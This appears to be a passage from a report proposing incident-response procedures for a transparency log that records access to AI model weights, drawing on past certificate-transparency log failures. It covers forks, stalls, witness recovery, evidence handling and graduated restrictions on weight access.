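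Google's engineers follow a similar order when a certificate log seems faulty. According to slides on transparency.dev, they check the log and their own monitoring before they contact the operator or discuss retiring the log. An incident lead for a weight-access log should respond within one hour, rather than the 24 hours Google aims for, because a thief could copy a terabyte in minutes.

### Conflicting tree heads

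Once the lead has verified the signatures and the conflict, the checkers should treat it as an attack until they have evidence of another cause. Ayer made this point about the Venafi log, which had forked because of a restored backup. He wrote that Venafi might not be malicious, but that its actions looked the same as those of a malicious log.

The signed tree heads proved that the Venafi log had forked, but explaining how required saved copies of the entries. Google's two monitors had missed the bad tree head, and Ayer had kept only the hashes of the entries. Kurt Roeckx, another observer, had downloaded the entries within seconds of the bad tree head's appearance. Venafi later showed where each misplaced entry appeared in the restored log.

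While Chrome and others debated what to do, Venafi's log failed again. On 13 March 2017, a new server couldn't find its backup, started with an empty database and signed a tree head with no entries. Chrome then removed the log as a precaution, though it praised Venafi's unusually detailed reports. Likewise, the checkers should give an AI developer credit for a full explanation but still require a successor log.

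### A log that stops growing

In a padded log, a missing tree head always needs an explanation. The lead should ask several witnesses for the tree size they last cosigned. If any witness has seen a newer tree than the checkers have, the developer may be hiding it from the checkers. If none has, the log has probably stalled.

A log can stall without losing any entries. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a certificate log that slowed down for half an hour because another party was sending it up to 400 certificates a second. The log rejected most new submissions but kept every certificate it had accepted. Automatic monitoring detected the late tree head and alerted two people, but Valsorda's phone had run out of battery, so a colleague handled the incident alone. An incident lead for a weight-access log therefore needs at least one deputy.

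Operators may also stop a log deliberately. In December 2025, TrustAsia suspended submissions to a log that was producing errors. About 12 hours later, the company had found the cause and was gradually reopening the log (Yang, 2025, *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*). A weight-access log should reopen only after the outside monitor has compared its entries with the weight servers' own records for the missing hours.

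Monitors should keep watching a log after it has closed. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* describes a log that briefly reappeared in January 2022 with 1,780 additional entries, each about a week old. Monitors that had stopped watching after the shutdown announcement missed them. When a certificate log closes to new entries, Chrome publishes its final size so anyone can tell if it grows again. The witnesses of a weight-access log should cosign the final tree head and then refuse anything larger.

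### A witness that has lost its record

A witness that has lost its record must stop signing immediately. In the example, the log can continue with the other six witnesses. The witness's operator should announce the loss directly to the checkers.

To recover, the witness collects the latest tree heads from every checker and from the other witnesses. It finds the largest one that has its own cosignature and a full quorum, then asks for consistency proofs linking all the others to it. If all the proofs verify, the witness can resume from the largest tree head collected. If one fails, the checkers may have found a fork. If the operator can't establish what the witness last signed, the witness should rejoin the list as a new member with a new key.

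### What to save and whom to tell

Checkers should save the evidence before anyone restarts a machine or updates its software. A comment in Go's source code warns that two signed tree heads alone don't prove an inconsistency. The lead should therefore collect:

- both tree heads, exactly as received, with every cosignature
- the consistency proofs, or the requests for them and the developer's replies
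- the log's public key and the version of the witness list in use
- the monitor's copy of the disputed entries and their salts
- each witness's stored record and any requests it refused
- access records from the weight servers, and network records from the cloud host

The records and salts should go only to people with clearance. Everyone else can receive the tree heads and proofs.

The lead should send that evidence to all ten checkers and all seven witnesses at the same time, using contact details they exchanged during set-up and a channel the developer doesn't run. The lead should also telephone the regulator and the chair of the board committee. The lead should contact the developer only after these steps, starting with its head of security and general counsel. If the lead told the developer first, someone there would have time to delete server records or prepare a matching story.

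### Whether to stop access to the weights

Stopping every use of the weights would shut down the developer's products, and a rival lab might welcome that. A single witness's complaint shouldn't be enough to cause it. The board should approve a graduated response in advance:

| Sign of trouble | Access to the weights |
|---|---|
| One witness refuses or has lost its record | Continues normally |
| No quorum, but the log is still recording entries | Continues for up to a day, then staff can't make new copies |
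| The log has stopped recording entries | Copies, moves and direct reads by staff stop at once |
| The monitor can't reproduce the signed root | Copies, moves and direct reads by staff stop at once |
| The lead has verified conflicting tree heads | As above, and the developer also blocks large outgoing transfers and changes the encryption keys for stored weights |

Servers that already have the weights in memory can usually keep answering customers, but the developer should disconnect any that show signs of an intrusion. These measures would not recover a copy of the weights that had already left the company, but they could prevent another from leaving.

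The lead should have authority to order these restrictions, and management shouldn't be able to lift them alone. After a fork, normal access should resume only when the developer has explained the cause, the outside monitor has confirmed the explanation from its own evidence, and at least five witnesses have cosigned the successor log.
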